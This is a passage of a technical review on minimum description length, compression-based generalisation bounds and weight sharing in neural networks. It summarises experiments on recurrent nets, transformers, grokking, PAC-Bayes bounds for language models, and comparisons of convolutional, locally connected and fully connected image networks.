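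Lan and colleagues used recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and use the same weights at each step. The code for each network lists every unit, its activation function and its connections. Each weight is a fraction, and simple fractions take fewer bits. For example, 1/10 takes about 12 bits, while 1117/50,000 takes 57, even though it is a smaller number. Gradient descent can't minimise a length that changes in jumps, so they used a genetic algorithm. It kept a population of 125,000 networks and, in each of 25,000 generations, made random changes to the better ones and discarded the worse ones.

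Lan and colleagues also trained standard recurrent networks in 84 configurations and chose the one that did best on the test set. With 500 training strings of a's and b's, the standard network predicted 99.8% of the predictable symbols correctly, and the description-length network predicted all of them. For addition, with 400 training examples, the standard network scored 79% and the description-length network 100%. For several of the languages, Lan and colleagues proved that their network is correct on strings of any length, which no finite test can establish. However, on a language with four letters in equal numbers, the description-length network scored only 69% with 100 training strings, while the best standard network scored 99.8%.

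That comparison changes the search method as well as the objective. To separate their effects, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started from networks that already solved the task perfectly. Minimising a suitable objective should keep such a network or replace it with one at least as good. They compared description length with an L1 penalty on the weights' absolute values, an L2 penalty on their squares, and no penalty. All four used the same genetic algorithm, and the version with no penalty capped network size.

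Each cell below gives the final network's size in bits, then the percentage by which its loss on test strings exceeded the lowest possible.

| Language | Perfect network | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal a's and b's | 139 | 139; 0.1% | 460; 0.2% | 600; 11.4% | 430; 13.0% |
| Equal a's, b's and c's | 241 | 241; 0.0% | 366; 0.1% | 602; 3.2% | 736; 0.6% |
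| Matched parentheses | 113 | 113; 0.1% | 753; 7.5% | 1,140; 10.7% | 353; 15.1% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 579 | 327; 2.0% | 1,629; 16.1% | 2,248; 21.3% | 1,757; 12.5% |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431; −0.4% | 1,268; 1.0% | 1,200; 1.4% | 3,004; 7.0% |
| Toy English | 870 | 414; 2.0% | 1,215; 12.6% | 1,330; 21.0% | 2,625; 39.4% |

With the other three objectives, the search moved to larger networks that fitted the training strings better than the true rule does, but fitted the test strings worse. Many of these networks gave at least one correct symbol a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite. Abudy and colleagues therefore replaced the zeros with a tiny positive number, so the percentages understate how wrong these networks were.

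Minimising description length didn't always preserve the perfect solution either. For two kinds of bracket, the search shortened the network's description by 252 bits and lengthened the training data's by about 9 bits. This reduced the total, but the resulting network is slightly wrong. With so few training strings, the shortest total description doesn't have to contain the true rule. When the search could change only the weights, it shortened the perfect network to 490 bits with no loss of accuracy.

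There is less evidence on ordinary training. Abudy and colleagues ran gradient descent from perfect networks for the three languages where this was possible, but had no description-length version for comparison. With no penalty, the excess loss on matched parentheses rose only from 0.8% to 1.0%. It reached 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2, but these networks had not overfitted, because their fit to the training strings also got worse. The penalties had pulled useful weights towards zero, and Abudy and colleagues tried only one penalty strength. The encoded size rose from 148 bits to about 5,000 with or without a penalty, probably mainly because even a tiny change to a weight turns a simple fraction into a long one.

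A recurrent network is a loop, since it applies the same weights to every symbol. In these experiments, a loop was therefore not enough to stop training from moving away from a short solution.

### A description-length objective for transformers

Shaw and colleagues wanted an objective that gradient descent could minimise and that would still reward any regularity a program can express. Their standard of comparison is the best possible two-part message for labels Y given inputs X:

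C(Y | X) = min over f of [ K(f) − log₂ p(Y | X, f) ].

They call a family of codes asymptotically optimal if its shortest message comes within a constant of this length as the transformers grow. In the limit, the networks must be able to compute every computable function, and for each function f, at least one setting of the weights that computes it must have a code length within a constant of K(f).

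Their first construction, in which the weights act as an interpreter for a stored program, assigns zero probability to every other setting of the weights, which makes it useless for training. The second uses noisy weights and the bits-back code, with a mixture of Gaussians as the prior. Training adjusts the prior along with the weights, much as in Nowlan and Hinton's soft weight-sharing.

The proof that this objective is also asymptotically optimal depends on how cheaply a weight can store one bit of a program:

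1. Give the prior two very narrow peaks of equal height, at −1 and 1. A weight fixed at either peak then takes exactly one bit. With a single bell curve centred on 0, storing the bit reliably takes well over one.
2. Let every weight in the unused part of the program's memory keep the prior's own distribution. Its divergence from the prior is zero, so it takes no bits.
3. Use the same weights in every layer. A program that runs for longer then needs more layers but no more weights.

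A program of |z| bits therefore takes |z| bits plus a constant. Shaw and colleagues also analysed simpler codes. One that rounds the weights, chooses the length of the program's memory and ties the layers together takes |z| + log₂ R bits, up to a constant, where R is the largest memory allowed. If R is a million bits, a 1,000-bit program takes about 1,020 bits plus the constant. If the code has to send the whole memory, the bound is proportional to R instead. If the layers are untied as well, the bound also grows with the number of layers, so in this theory weight tying stops depth from adding to the description length.

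Shaw and colleagues tested the trainable objective on parity. The training set had 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits, and the test strings had 21 to 40. The transformer had 42 layers. For comparison, they used a compiler to write weights for a simple algorithm that moves along the string one position per layer and flips a running answer whenever it meets a 1.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
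|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks got every training string right. The compiled solution scores best on the objective because its description is about 3,200 times shorter, but training didn't find this short solution. Sending the labels without a network would take 100,000 bits, and using the network trained from random weights makes the message 28 times longer than that. Switching from the Adam optimiser to plain stochastic gradient descent gave a worse result, a network that no longer fitted its training data.

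To see what was going wrong, Shaw and colleagues tested a tiny network that only had to copy four binary digits. The best total from training that started with random weights was 337 bits, compared with 99 for weights they had chosen by hand. In the trained network, the prior had collapsed into a single broad peak, while the hand-made solution had several narrow ones. Training may have missed the shorter solution because narrow peaks save bits only once the weights have clustered around a few values, and a broad peak does little to make them cluster.

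The parity experiment varied the objective and the starting weights but not the weight tying, so it doesn't show whether tying weights changes which algorithm a transformer learns. It does show that the right objective isn't enough to make training find a short solution. Lan and colleagues' genetic algorithm could minimise description length directly, but its networks took only a few hundred bits to describe, and nobody has made such a search work on networks with billions of weights.

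### Complexity during grokking

In some tasks, ordinary training seems to reach a shorter solution, but only after a long delay. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new ones for thousands of further steps, and then starts getting them right. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) tracked the description length of small transformers through this process. The networks learned arithmetic modulo 113 from 20% or 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. A program that does the arithmetic would be far shorter than the list of answers to 20% of the sums, which takes about 17,400 bits to store.

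Compressing a network's weights directly shows almost nothing about how simple the network is, because most of their bits are noise from random initialisation and training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore looked for the most compressible network that behaves nearly the same. They rounded the weights, replaced matrices with low-rank approximations, and compressed the result with bzip2. They kept the smallest file that changed the loss by less than a set amount. These files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by naive methods.

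In networks trained with weight decay or a stronger penalty, the description length rose while the network memorised and fell as it began to generalise. Without a penalty, it stayed high and the network never generalised. The timing fits the idea that the network replaces a long solution with a short one, but the penalties could cause the compression and the generalisation separately. DeMoss and colleagues' own penalty directly favours low-rank matrices, which their measure then counts as simple. Weight decay doesn't directly favour them, so the fall in networks trained with it is better evidence. That fall is also harder to detect, and it did not appear for addition and subtraction when the measure used rounding alone.

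Even the shortest descriptions were too long for an informative Occam bound. With about 2,550 training examples, the description would have to be under roughly 5,000 bits.

*Grokking as Compression* (2023) reports a similar result using a different measure, which tracks how far a network departs from a single linear map. It studies fully connected networks learning addition, combinations of permutations, and the bitwise logical operation XOR. The measure fell between memorising and generalising in all three tasks. On XOR, the measure rose briefly and fell again after the network had generalised, so changes in complexity and in test accuracy don't always happen together. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in other kinds of model and proposes a mechanism that relies on a complexity penalty, without claiming that every case needs one.

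### When the simple rule is the wrong one

If most photographs of water birds in a training set show water in the background, "water means water bird" is a simple rule that fits most of the examples, but it fails on a duck standing in a field. Harshay Shah and colleagues named this kind of problem in the title of their 2020 paper, "The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks".

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses two-part codes to predict when a network will rely on such a cue. Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and then 0.5 bits per label, while a rule based on the bird's shape takes 2,000 bits and then 0.1 bits per label. The background rule gives the shorter message up to 4,750 examples, and the shape rule gives the shorter one beyond that. More data, or more photographs of ducks in fields, would then favour the shape rule.

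More training data can also hurt generalisation. If the photographs came from several sources, each with its own watermark, a network could learn which watermarks go with which birds. That rule takes many bits because it has to list the watermarks, but it may predict the training labels better than shape alone. A preference for simplicity keeps the network from learning this rule when there is little data, but with enough data the network can learn it anyway.

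In the experiments, networks had to sort handwritten digits into small and large. Colour was the simple misleading cue, and a set of watermarks was the complex one. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to shape in one set-up and from shape to watermarks in the other. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although real networks switched gradually while the theory predicts a sudden change.

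The high correlation is less surprising because the description lengths are prequential surpluses, measured by training the same kind of network on each cue alone. The experiment therefore largely shows that networks first use what they learn fastest. It provides little evidence about whether the fastest rule to learn also has the shortest program. On parity it evidently didn't, since an 870-bit solution existed but training from random weights settled on one that failed on longer strings.

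## Description lengths measured on trained networks

Training can miss a short solution even when one exists, so researchers have to measure a trained network's description length rather than infer it from the architecture's. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained ordinary image networks on the result, changing nothing else.

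| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 10.5% |

In all six runs, the network got at least 99.8% of its training labels right. Inception had the same source code, number of weights and training method in both runs, but its generalisation gap rose from 14 to 90 percentage points. A quantity that depends only on the architecture has the same value in both runs, so it can't account for the difference. The usual safeguards against overfitting don't account for it either, since switching off weight decay and random cropping of the photographs lowered Inception's test accuracy with true labels only from 89% to 86%.

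Architecture affects generalisation when the labels are true. The fully connected network has slightly more weights than Inception, and the gap between its training and test accuracy was 48 percentage points.

The description length of the trained weights can differ between the two runs. CIFAR-10's 50,000 random labels contain 166,000 bits, and anyone with the photographs and the trained network can recover nearly all the labels. The shortest description of that network is therefore almost certainly about 166,000 bits or more. At that length the Occam bound limits the gap to 1.3, which is uninformative. The bound should be uninformative for a network that has learned nothing general. A network that fits the true labels could have a much shorter description.

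### Compressing a network to a few thousand bits

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, looked for such descriptions by making the network compressible during training:

1. Generate starting weights θ₀ and a large random matrix P from a seed. Train only a short list w of d numbers, and set the network's weights to θ = θ₀ + Pw.
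2. Round each number in w to one of a few values, and train those values too.
3. Encode the rounded list, with fewer bits for the more common values.
4. Put the length of the code and the rounded network's training error into the bound.

Bob can regenerate θ₀ and P from the seed, so Alice sends only w and the table of values. If w has 1,000 numbers, each rounded to one of seven values and taking two bits on average, the message is about 2,200 bits long. With 50,000 examples, a message of that length limits the gap to 0.15, however many weights the network has.

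The table gives the resulting limits on test error, with 95% confidence. The last column is for networks that started from weights already trained on a different set of images.

| Data set | Error from guessing | Best earlier limit | Lotfi and colleagues | With pre-trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 21.7% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 46.5% | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 89.9% | 58.2% | 35.1% |
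| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | – |

The best MNIST network took about 3,000 bits. The limits for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are better than guessing, but only just.

Pre-trained weights shorten the description because the sender and receiver both already have them, so the sender transmits only the changes. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies this idea to language models that grade answers. The original model stays frozen, so the description contains only a small set of added weights. The resulting bound limits overfitting to the new data, but it doesn't explain why the original model was useful.

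### Symmetry and shuffled pixels

Lotfi and colleagues also compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one. Each had 500,000 weights, so the two took the same number of bits before compression. After training on CIFAR-10, the convolutional network compressed further, and the upper limit on its error was lower. When they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, the convolutional network became much less compressible and its limit rose above the fully connected network's. When they shuffled the labels instead, neither network had an informative limit at any value of d.

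Sharing weights across rotations had a similar benefit. A network that treats eight orientations alike compressed better than an ordinary one on rotated handwritten digits, which have the matching symmetry.

These experiments support the argument from repetition when the data has the same symmetry as the weight sharing. In that case, sharing was associated with a shorter description of what the network learned. For convolution, the advantage reversed when the symmetry was removed, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing because a convolution also connects each unit to only a few neighbouring pixels.

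Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. The bound applies to the compressed network, not to the one an engineer would normally train. It also favours networks with fewer weights, although larger networks usually generalise better in practice.

### Bounds for language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) counts each document as one example, because the words within it depend on each other. It combines random subspaces with low-rank corrections to give the first informative bounds for language models, including some with over 800 million weights. But according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), those bounds were informative only for versions of GPT-2 compressed so severely that they wrote ungrammatical text.

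The 2024 paper instead counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and extends the guarantee to models with 70 billion weights. The tokens don't have to be independent, because the theorem compares the loss on each token with the expected loss given the text before it. As a result, the guarantee covers only new continuations of the training texts rather than new documents.

Engineers often train language models on about 20 tokens per weight, because this makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, showed that generalisation bounds tighten as models grow at this fixed ratio. Rounding weights to a fixed number of bits reduces accuracy less in larger models, and their loss also varies less.

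Rounding still gives a length proportional to the number of weights. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a code based on the training run. A "student" model trains on text that it generates itself, and a "teacher" model, trained on real data, selects which samples to use. Bob has the same student and the same random numbers, so he can generate the same candidates, and Alice sends only the index of each selected sample. A prequential code, by contrast, has to transmit the exact training text, including everything unpredictable in it.

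The number of bits depends on how much the two models disagree. Suppose the student gives each of two words a probability of 1/2 and the teacher gives them 3/4 and 1/4. Alice needs one bit to send a particular word with the student's code. If she only has to send a random word that follows the teacher's probabilities, she needs about 0.19 bits, plus an overhead that becomes negligible in large batches.

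For transformers with 100 million weights, the new code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as a prequential code. With the new code, the description needed to reach a given loss also became shorter as the number of weights grew a hundredfold, reversing the earlier preference for small networks. Averaging the predictions of up to eight separately initialised models shortened it too. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the greater computing power that larger models use to decode the message.

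They put the length L into a bound for language models, which limits the loss on new text to approximately

training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C, where C ≈ L ln 2 / D.

D is the number of training tokens, V is the vocabulary size, and Σ depends on how much the loss varies. With 20 training tokens per weight and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, the term C ln V is 1.5 at four bits per weight and 0.38 at one bit per weight, which is roughly what Qiu and colleagues achieved. The bits per weight kept falling as the models grew, so the researchers' bounds tightened with scale.

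These bounds apply to the student, which closely imitates a normally trained model. Qiu and colleagues varied model size, the number of models averaged and the data, but didn't compare networks with tied and untied weights. Their coding scheme would suit that comparison well, because the description length it gives doesn't automatically increase with the number of weights.

### Prequential regret

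Blier and Ollivier's prequential code lengths from 2018 include the bits needed to encode both the labels and the model. Yang and colleagues subtract the bits the final network would need to encode the same labels and use only the remainder, which they call the prequential regret. In the cat photograph example, it was 2.1 bits.

To compute the description length, they divide the training labels into up to 40 blocks of increasing size. They encode the first block with the same number of bits per label as guessing, then retrain the network before encoding each later block.

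All 540 CIFAR-10 networks were convolutional ResNets, covering every combination of three depths, three strengths of weight decay, three batch sizes, four random seeds and five samples of 15,000 photographs. Another 99 networks were trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, varying depth, weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training) one at a time. The correlation between regret and the generalisation gap was above 0.9 on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, a rival measure of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error.

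Yang and colleagues changed only the depth of the architecture, which determines how many times the block design repeats. They didn't vary weight tying.

The way the regret is calculated makes a high correlation likely. The network encodes each block before training on it, so its loss on that block is in effect a test loss. Subtracting the final network's loss on the same labels, which is usually small, leaves roughly the generalisation gap at that stage, and the regret is the sum of these gaps. In the CIFAR-10 runs, half of the labels were in blocks that the network encoded after training on more than 40% of the data. The regret therefore largely measures how badly the same network generalised when trained on somewhat less data.

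Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test error from the regret, but it is uninformative however small the regret is. Their proof starts with a pool of examples and splits it at random into training and test sets. The code has to specify which split occurred, and it gives every split the same probability. If a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong, the chance that a random split would separate the examples this way is one over the number of splits. The code can't give the split a higher probability than that, so the bound can't rule this network out. The same holds if the network makes some training errors. The evidence that regret measures generalisation therefore comes from the correlation rather than from this theorem.

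Qiu and colleagues describe the same subtraction as a non-rigorous estimate of a model's size, because it doesn't give a message from which Bob could rebuild the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses a related quantity, which subtracts the final network's loss on test data instead. The two differ most when a network memorises. On random labels, the regret would be about 166,000 bits or more, because no network can predict the next block. The quantity based on test loss would be roughly zero, because the final network can't predict the test labels either.

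### How large a region behaves the same

Bushnaq's bound depends on the fraction of weight settings that behave almost the same as a given one. Volume measures estimate a similar quantity for a trained network. They estimate the probability that random starting weights would fall in the region around the trained weights where the behaviour barely changes. If this probability is 2^(−L), the network can be described in about L bits.

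*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates this probability by measuring how far the trained weights can move in random directions before the network's behaviour changes by a set amount. Most of the volume of the region within that limit comes from a few rare directions in which the weights can move very far, and a plain random search almost never finds them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore used information from training to try the flatter directions more often.

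For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability was one in 10^360,000,000. This corresponds to a description length of 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per weight, which is more than storing each weight as an ordinary 32-bit number would take. The method tends to underestimate the volume, so the true description length is probably shorter. Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the totals. Among networks that fit their training data, those that overfitted had smaller volumes and therefore longer descriptions.

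Scherlis and Belrose also found that the description length of a language model increases during training. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the complexity of the weights falls as a network learns. The results are compatible because the two measures treat random weights differently. Scherlis and Belrose's volume measure uses the distribution of random starting weights as its prior, so an untrained network takes hardly any bits to describe. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues estimate the complexity of the list of weights itself, which is at its maximum when the weights are random.

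The method estimates a network's description length by rounding the weights, separating the binary digits into layers, and cutting each layer into 4 × 4 squares. It looks up each distinct square in a table made by running huge numbers of small Turing machines. The estimate also rose during overfitting and correlated with generalisation. But there are only 65,536 possible squares, and the method counts how often each one occurs without recording where. It therefore can't detect copied blocks, and neither can a code that treats each weight separately.

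Volume measures also miss copies in an untied network, because the prior draws each weight independently. If every weight in the 24-block transformer takes four bits, the total is 1.2 billion bits, even if all the blocks are identical. In the looped version, changing one weight affects the computation in 24 places. If those effects simply add up, each weight must be 24 times as precise, which takes another 4.6 bits per weight and gives a total of 108 million bits.

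Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, studies how the volume shrinks as the requirement gets stricter. Let V(c) be the volume of the region where the loss rises by at most c. For small c,

V(c) ∝ c^λ,

approximately, where λ is the local learning coefficient. Halving c therefore adds about λ bits. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. Directions in which the loss rises more slowly reduce it. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that there is a two-part code whose surplus length depends on λ, so the coefficient does measure a kind of description length.

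But this description length is not the length of a program. For example, a program might have one symbol that the computer misreads with probability ε, and its output might be allowed to be wrong at most once in 10,000 runs. If the program reads the symbol once, ε can be at most 0.0001, and specifying the symbol that precisely takes 13.3 bits. If the program reads the symbol three times and takes a majority vote, it fails with probability about 3ε², so ε can be as large as 0.0058, which takes only 7.4 bits.

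The voting program is longer and slower, but it occupies a larger region. With squared error as the loss, this symbol contributes 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2. Favouring large regions therefore partly means favouring programs that tolerate errors, which may be longer than fragile programs that give the same answers. It is unknown how strongly gradient descent favours error correction.

### Measures that fail

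Uniform convergence guarantees hold for every model in a set at once, as the Occam bound does. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed cases where such guarantees fail even though the networks generalise well. They considered only the classifiers that gradient descent produces, all with a test error below some small ε. Even for this set, the tightest two-sided bound on the gap between training and test error is above 1 − ε.

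The difficulty comes from harmless memorisation. Suppose each example combines a clear signal with a lot of random noise, and the classifier learns the signal but also memorises the noise in its training examples. It still does well on new examples, because their noise is unrelated to what it memorised. But it would misclassify every training example if the noise in them were reversed. The reversed examples are as likely to occur as the originals, so a guarantee that covers every possible sample has to allow for them.

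*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) acknowledges that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. The compression bounds avoid the failure of uniform convergence in another way. A 3,000-bit description is too short to encode the noise in 60,000 photographs, so compression removes the memorised part. However, the guarantee covers only the compressed network.

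In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained over 10,000 convolutional networks and compared more than 40 measures with the actual generalisation gaps. Some measures did well and others failed surprisingly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argues that averaging over many settings hides serious failures. For each of the 24 measures it examines, it finds at least one situation in which the measure always predicts the wrong direction of change. Most of them correctly predicted the effect of more training data, so a measure can be useful for one kind of comparison and misleading for another. A correlation across depths and weight decays, such as the one Yang and colleagues found, is therefore weak evidence that the regret would correctly predict the effect of tying weights.

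Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, report that small changes to training, such as a different learning rate, can reverse the trend in a measure computed from the finished network's weights while barely affecting the network's performance. A bound based on the function a network computes was more stable in their tests. It uses the probability that a random network fits the training data, so it doesn't depend on which of many equivalent weight settings training reached. It still reflected differences in the complexity of the data.

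The most general objection comes from *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), which proves that when networks are large enough to fit anything, no bound computed from the training set and the trained network can be close to the true error for every data source and every learning algorithm. Two different data sources can happen to produce the same training set and the same network. The network's rule could be correct everywhere for one source, while the other assigns labels at random and the network has only memorised the ones it saw. The bound has the same value in both cases, so it must be far from the true error in at least one.

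The Occam bound doesn't need to be tight in every case. If the network has a short description, the second world is very unlikely to have produced the training set, because short networks can fit only a small fraction of the possible random labellings. If the description is long, the bound is loose and doesn't distinguish the two worlds. The theorem rules out a measure that works for all data, but not one that works well when the data allow short descriptions.

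### Predicting a gap and explaining it

Testing a network on held-out images predicts its generalisation gap better than most formulas do, but doesn't explain it. Some bounds have nearly the same limitation. Lotfi and colleagues lowered their upper bound on CIFAR-10 error from 58.2% to 16.6% by first training on part of the data and using the resulting weights as the prior. The description then covers only the changes made in training on the remaining data. They found that hardly any changes were needed, so the lower bound was essentially a test on held-out examples. They argue that the looser bound is more informative because it covers everything the network learned.

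The prequential regret has the same weakness, since it consists of losses on labels the network hasn't yet been trained on. The experiments with shuffled pixels are stronger evidence for an explanation, because Lotfi and colleagues changed the data but kept the networks the same, and the description lengths and error bounds changed together.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, think even these bounds leave a gap in the explanation. A compression bound is tight only if networks that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this compressibility to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real data sets. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this is a substantive assumption about the learning problem, and that calling it a preference for simplicity doesn't justify it.

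The bound doesn't depend on that assumption. Once someone has compressed an MNIST network to 3,000 bits, the limit on its error holds whatever made the compression possible. The short description therefore explains why this network couldn't have overfitted badly, but not why a network with such a short description could fit 60,000 labels or why training found it. For convolutional networks, part of the explanation is that a cat looks much the same wherever it appears in a photograph.

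## Image networks trained with and without shared filters

Convolution combines shared weights with local connections. Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels, which takes away the benefit of both at once. In 2020, Neyshabur separated the two effects by also training "locally connected" networks, which have a separate filter at each position.

A locally connected network can compute anything the convolutional one can, by using the same filter at every position. A fully connected network can compute the same functions as either by setting the unneeded weights to zero. So if a less restricted network does worse, training has failed to find a better function that the network could compute.

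Neyshabur designed two convolutional networks without pooling layers or residual connections, because these would have made the effect of convolution harder to isolate. The deep network has eight convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, and the shallow one has a single convolutional layer with 9 × 9 filters. Both end in two fully connected layers. At the widths used, the fully connected version of each network has 256 million weights. The table gives test accuracy after 4,000 passes through the training data.

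| Network | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, shared filters | 1.45 | 89.8% | 62.3% | 95.9% |
| Deep, separate filters | 3.42 | 86.1% | 55.7% | 95.9% |
| Deep, fully connected | 256 | 63.6% | 35.5% | 91.0% |
| Shallow, shared filters | 138 | 87.1% | 62.5% | 93.4% |
| Shallow, separate filters | 147 | 85.9% | 62.0% | 94.0% |
| Shallow, fully connected | 256 | 78.6% | 51.4% | 91.8% |

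On CIFAR-10, sharing filters adds 3.7 percentage points in the deep network and 1.2 in the shallow one, while local connections add 22.5 and 7.2. On house numbers, sharing makes no difference in the deep network and slightly hurts the shallow one. These photographs are cropped around a digit, so recognising the same shape in different places may help little.

All the networks also trained on randomly altered copies of the photographs. Such copies usually include shifted ones, from which a network with separate filters can learn that position doesn't matter. Without them, sharing filters might have helped more.

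### Weight counts and accuracy

If every weight takes the same number of bits, the comparisons within each design fit the description-length argument. In the deep network, local connections remove 253 million weights and sharing removes another 2 million. In the shallow network, they remove 109 million and 9 million. Each halving of the number of weights goes with a gain of 3 to 4 points in the deep network and roughly 9 to 13 in the shallow one, whether the halving comes from local connections or from sharing.

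Differences in accuracy between the designs don't follow the number of weights. The shallow convolutional network is more accurate than the deep locally connected one, although it has 40 times as many weights. The two fully connected networks have the same number of weights but differ in accuracy by 15 percentage points. Another fully connected network had the same depth and number of weights as the shallow one but fewer units in its first layer, and it reached only 75.1% accuracy.

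The totals also don't show how much sharing shrinks the layer where it applies. Neyshabur's formulas imply that the first layer of the shallow network has about 36,000 weights with shared filters, 9.3 million with separate filters and 118 million with full connections. Local connections make this layer 13 times smaller and sharing makes it another 256 times smaller, yet local connections improve accuracy six times as much as sharing does. The accuracy gains are therefore consistent with the number of bits saved, but not with the factor by which the layer shrinks.

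A weight count is only an upper bound on description length, so Neyshabur also compared how many weights different designs need to fit the training set to a given accuracy. A standard ResNet needed the fewest, followed by the deep convolutional network, the shallow one and a fully connected network. When each had about a billion weights, their test accuracies followed the same order on all three data sets, with the ResNet highest. This comparison is closer to the theory than a raw weight count, because a design that can fit the data with few weights allows a short description even if engineers then train a larger version. But four designs would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 24, and the three data sets are too similar to count as independent tests. The comparison also left out the locally connected networks, so it doesn't test sharing separately.

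### Learning which connections to keep

If local connections help because they shorten the description, a penalty on description length might lead a fully connected network to learn them. Neyshabur tested this with β-LASSO. At each training step, this method makes the usual update, moves every weight a small fixed amount towards zero, and then sets any weight below a threshold to zero.

A network's weights can be described with a complete table, which takes 16 bits per weight, or with a list of only the non-zero weights and their positions, which takes 44 bits per entry here. The list is shorter if fewer than about 36% of the weights are non-zero.

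With β-LASSO, the shallow fully connected network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.6% to 85.2%, almost matching the locally connected network's 85.9%. Its first-layer filters became local and often skipped adjacent pixels, which contain nearly the same information. Its first layer also had fewer non-zero weights than the locally connected network's. A fully connected network has no built-in information about the order of the pixels, so the method must have learned from the data which pixels belong together. It did have some guidance beyond the data, in the form of a stronger penalty on the first layer, which Neyshabur found improved accuracy.

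β-LASSO doesn't reward equal weights at different positions, so it doesn't lead to shared filters. A useful penalty would have to favour regular sharing patterns as well as equal weights, and Neyshabur left that for future work. The remaining gap to the convolutional network was only 1.9 points.

### How many examples each design needs

A fully connected network can imitate a convolutional one, so a proof that convolution needs fewer examples has to take the training method into account. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, use a symmetry of gradient descent. Suppose someone applies the same rotation to every input, in training and testing, so that each new number mixes all the old pixels. A fully connected network can compensate by rotating its first-layer weights. If those weights are initially drawn independently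 from a bell curve, all rotations of them are equally likely, so training works exactly as well on the rotated task as on the original.

In one task, the input is a list of 2*d* random numbers from a bell curve, and the label is the half with the larger sum of squares. A suitable two-layer convolutional network adds up the squares in each half and has only a few weights to learn, so the number of examples it needs doesn't grow with *d*. A fully connected network of any depth and width needs a number of examples proportional to *d*².

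The proof of the d² figure is a counting argument, like that of the Occam bound. A learner that does equally well on every rotated version of a task must tell those versions apart. The number of clearly different versions grows as 2 to a power proportional to d², and each label provides at most one bit. In effect, the fully connected network has to learn the input's orientation from examples, which is information the convolutional architecture already contains.

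The result covers gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, but not Adam or AdaGrad, which adjust the step size for each weight separately. Rotating the inputs can change the outcome of training with Adam or AdaGrad, but reordering the pixels the same way in every image can't. For these methods, Li and colleagues prove a weaker result using one-dimensional images with two white pixels, which are either adjacent or one pixel apart. With 1,000 pixels, a fully connected network needs at least 100 examples to get its average error down to 25%. Seven examples are enough to find, with 95% confidence, a convolutional network that makes no errors.

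Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) object in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* that comparing sums of squares is unlike recognising a cat, which is a local pattern that can appear anywhere in an image. In their task, an image consists of k patches of d numbers each. One randomly chosen patch contains either a fixed pattern or its negative, and there is noise in every patch. The network has to classify the image by which of the two patterns it contains.

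The paper proves results for all three designs. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors and the noise level. The last column is for 64 patches of 48 numbers each, the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

| Design | Filter weights | Examples needed | With k = 64, d = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared filter | d | at most k + d | at most 112 |
| Separate filters | kd | between kd and k(k + d) | 3,072 to 7,168 |
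| Fully connected | k²d | at least k²d | at least 196,608 |

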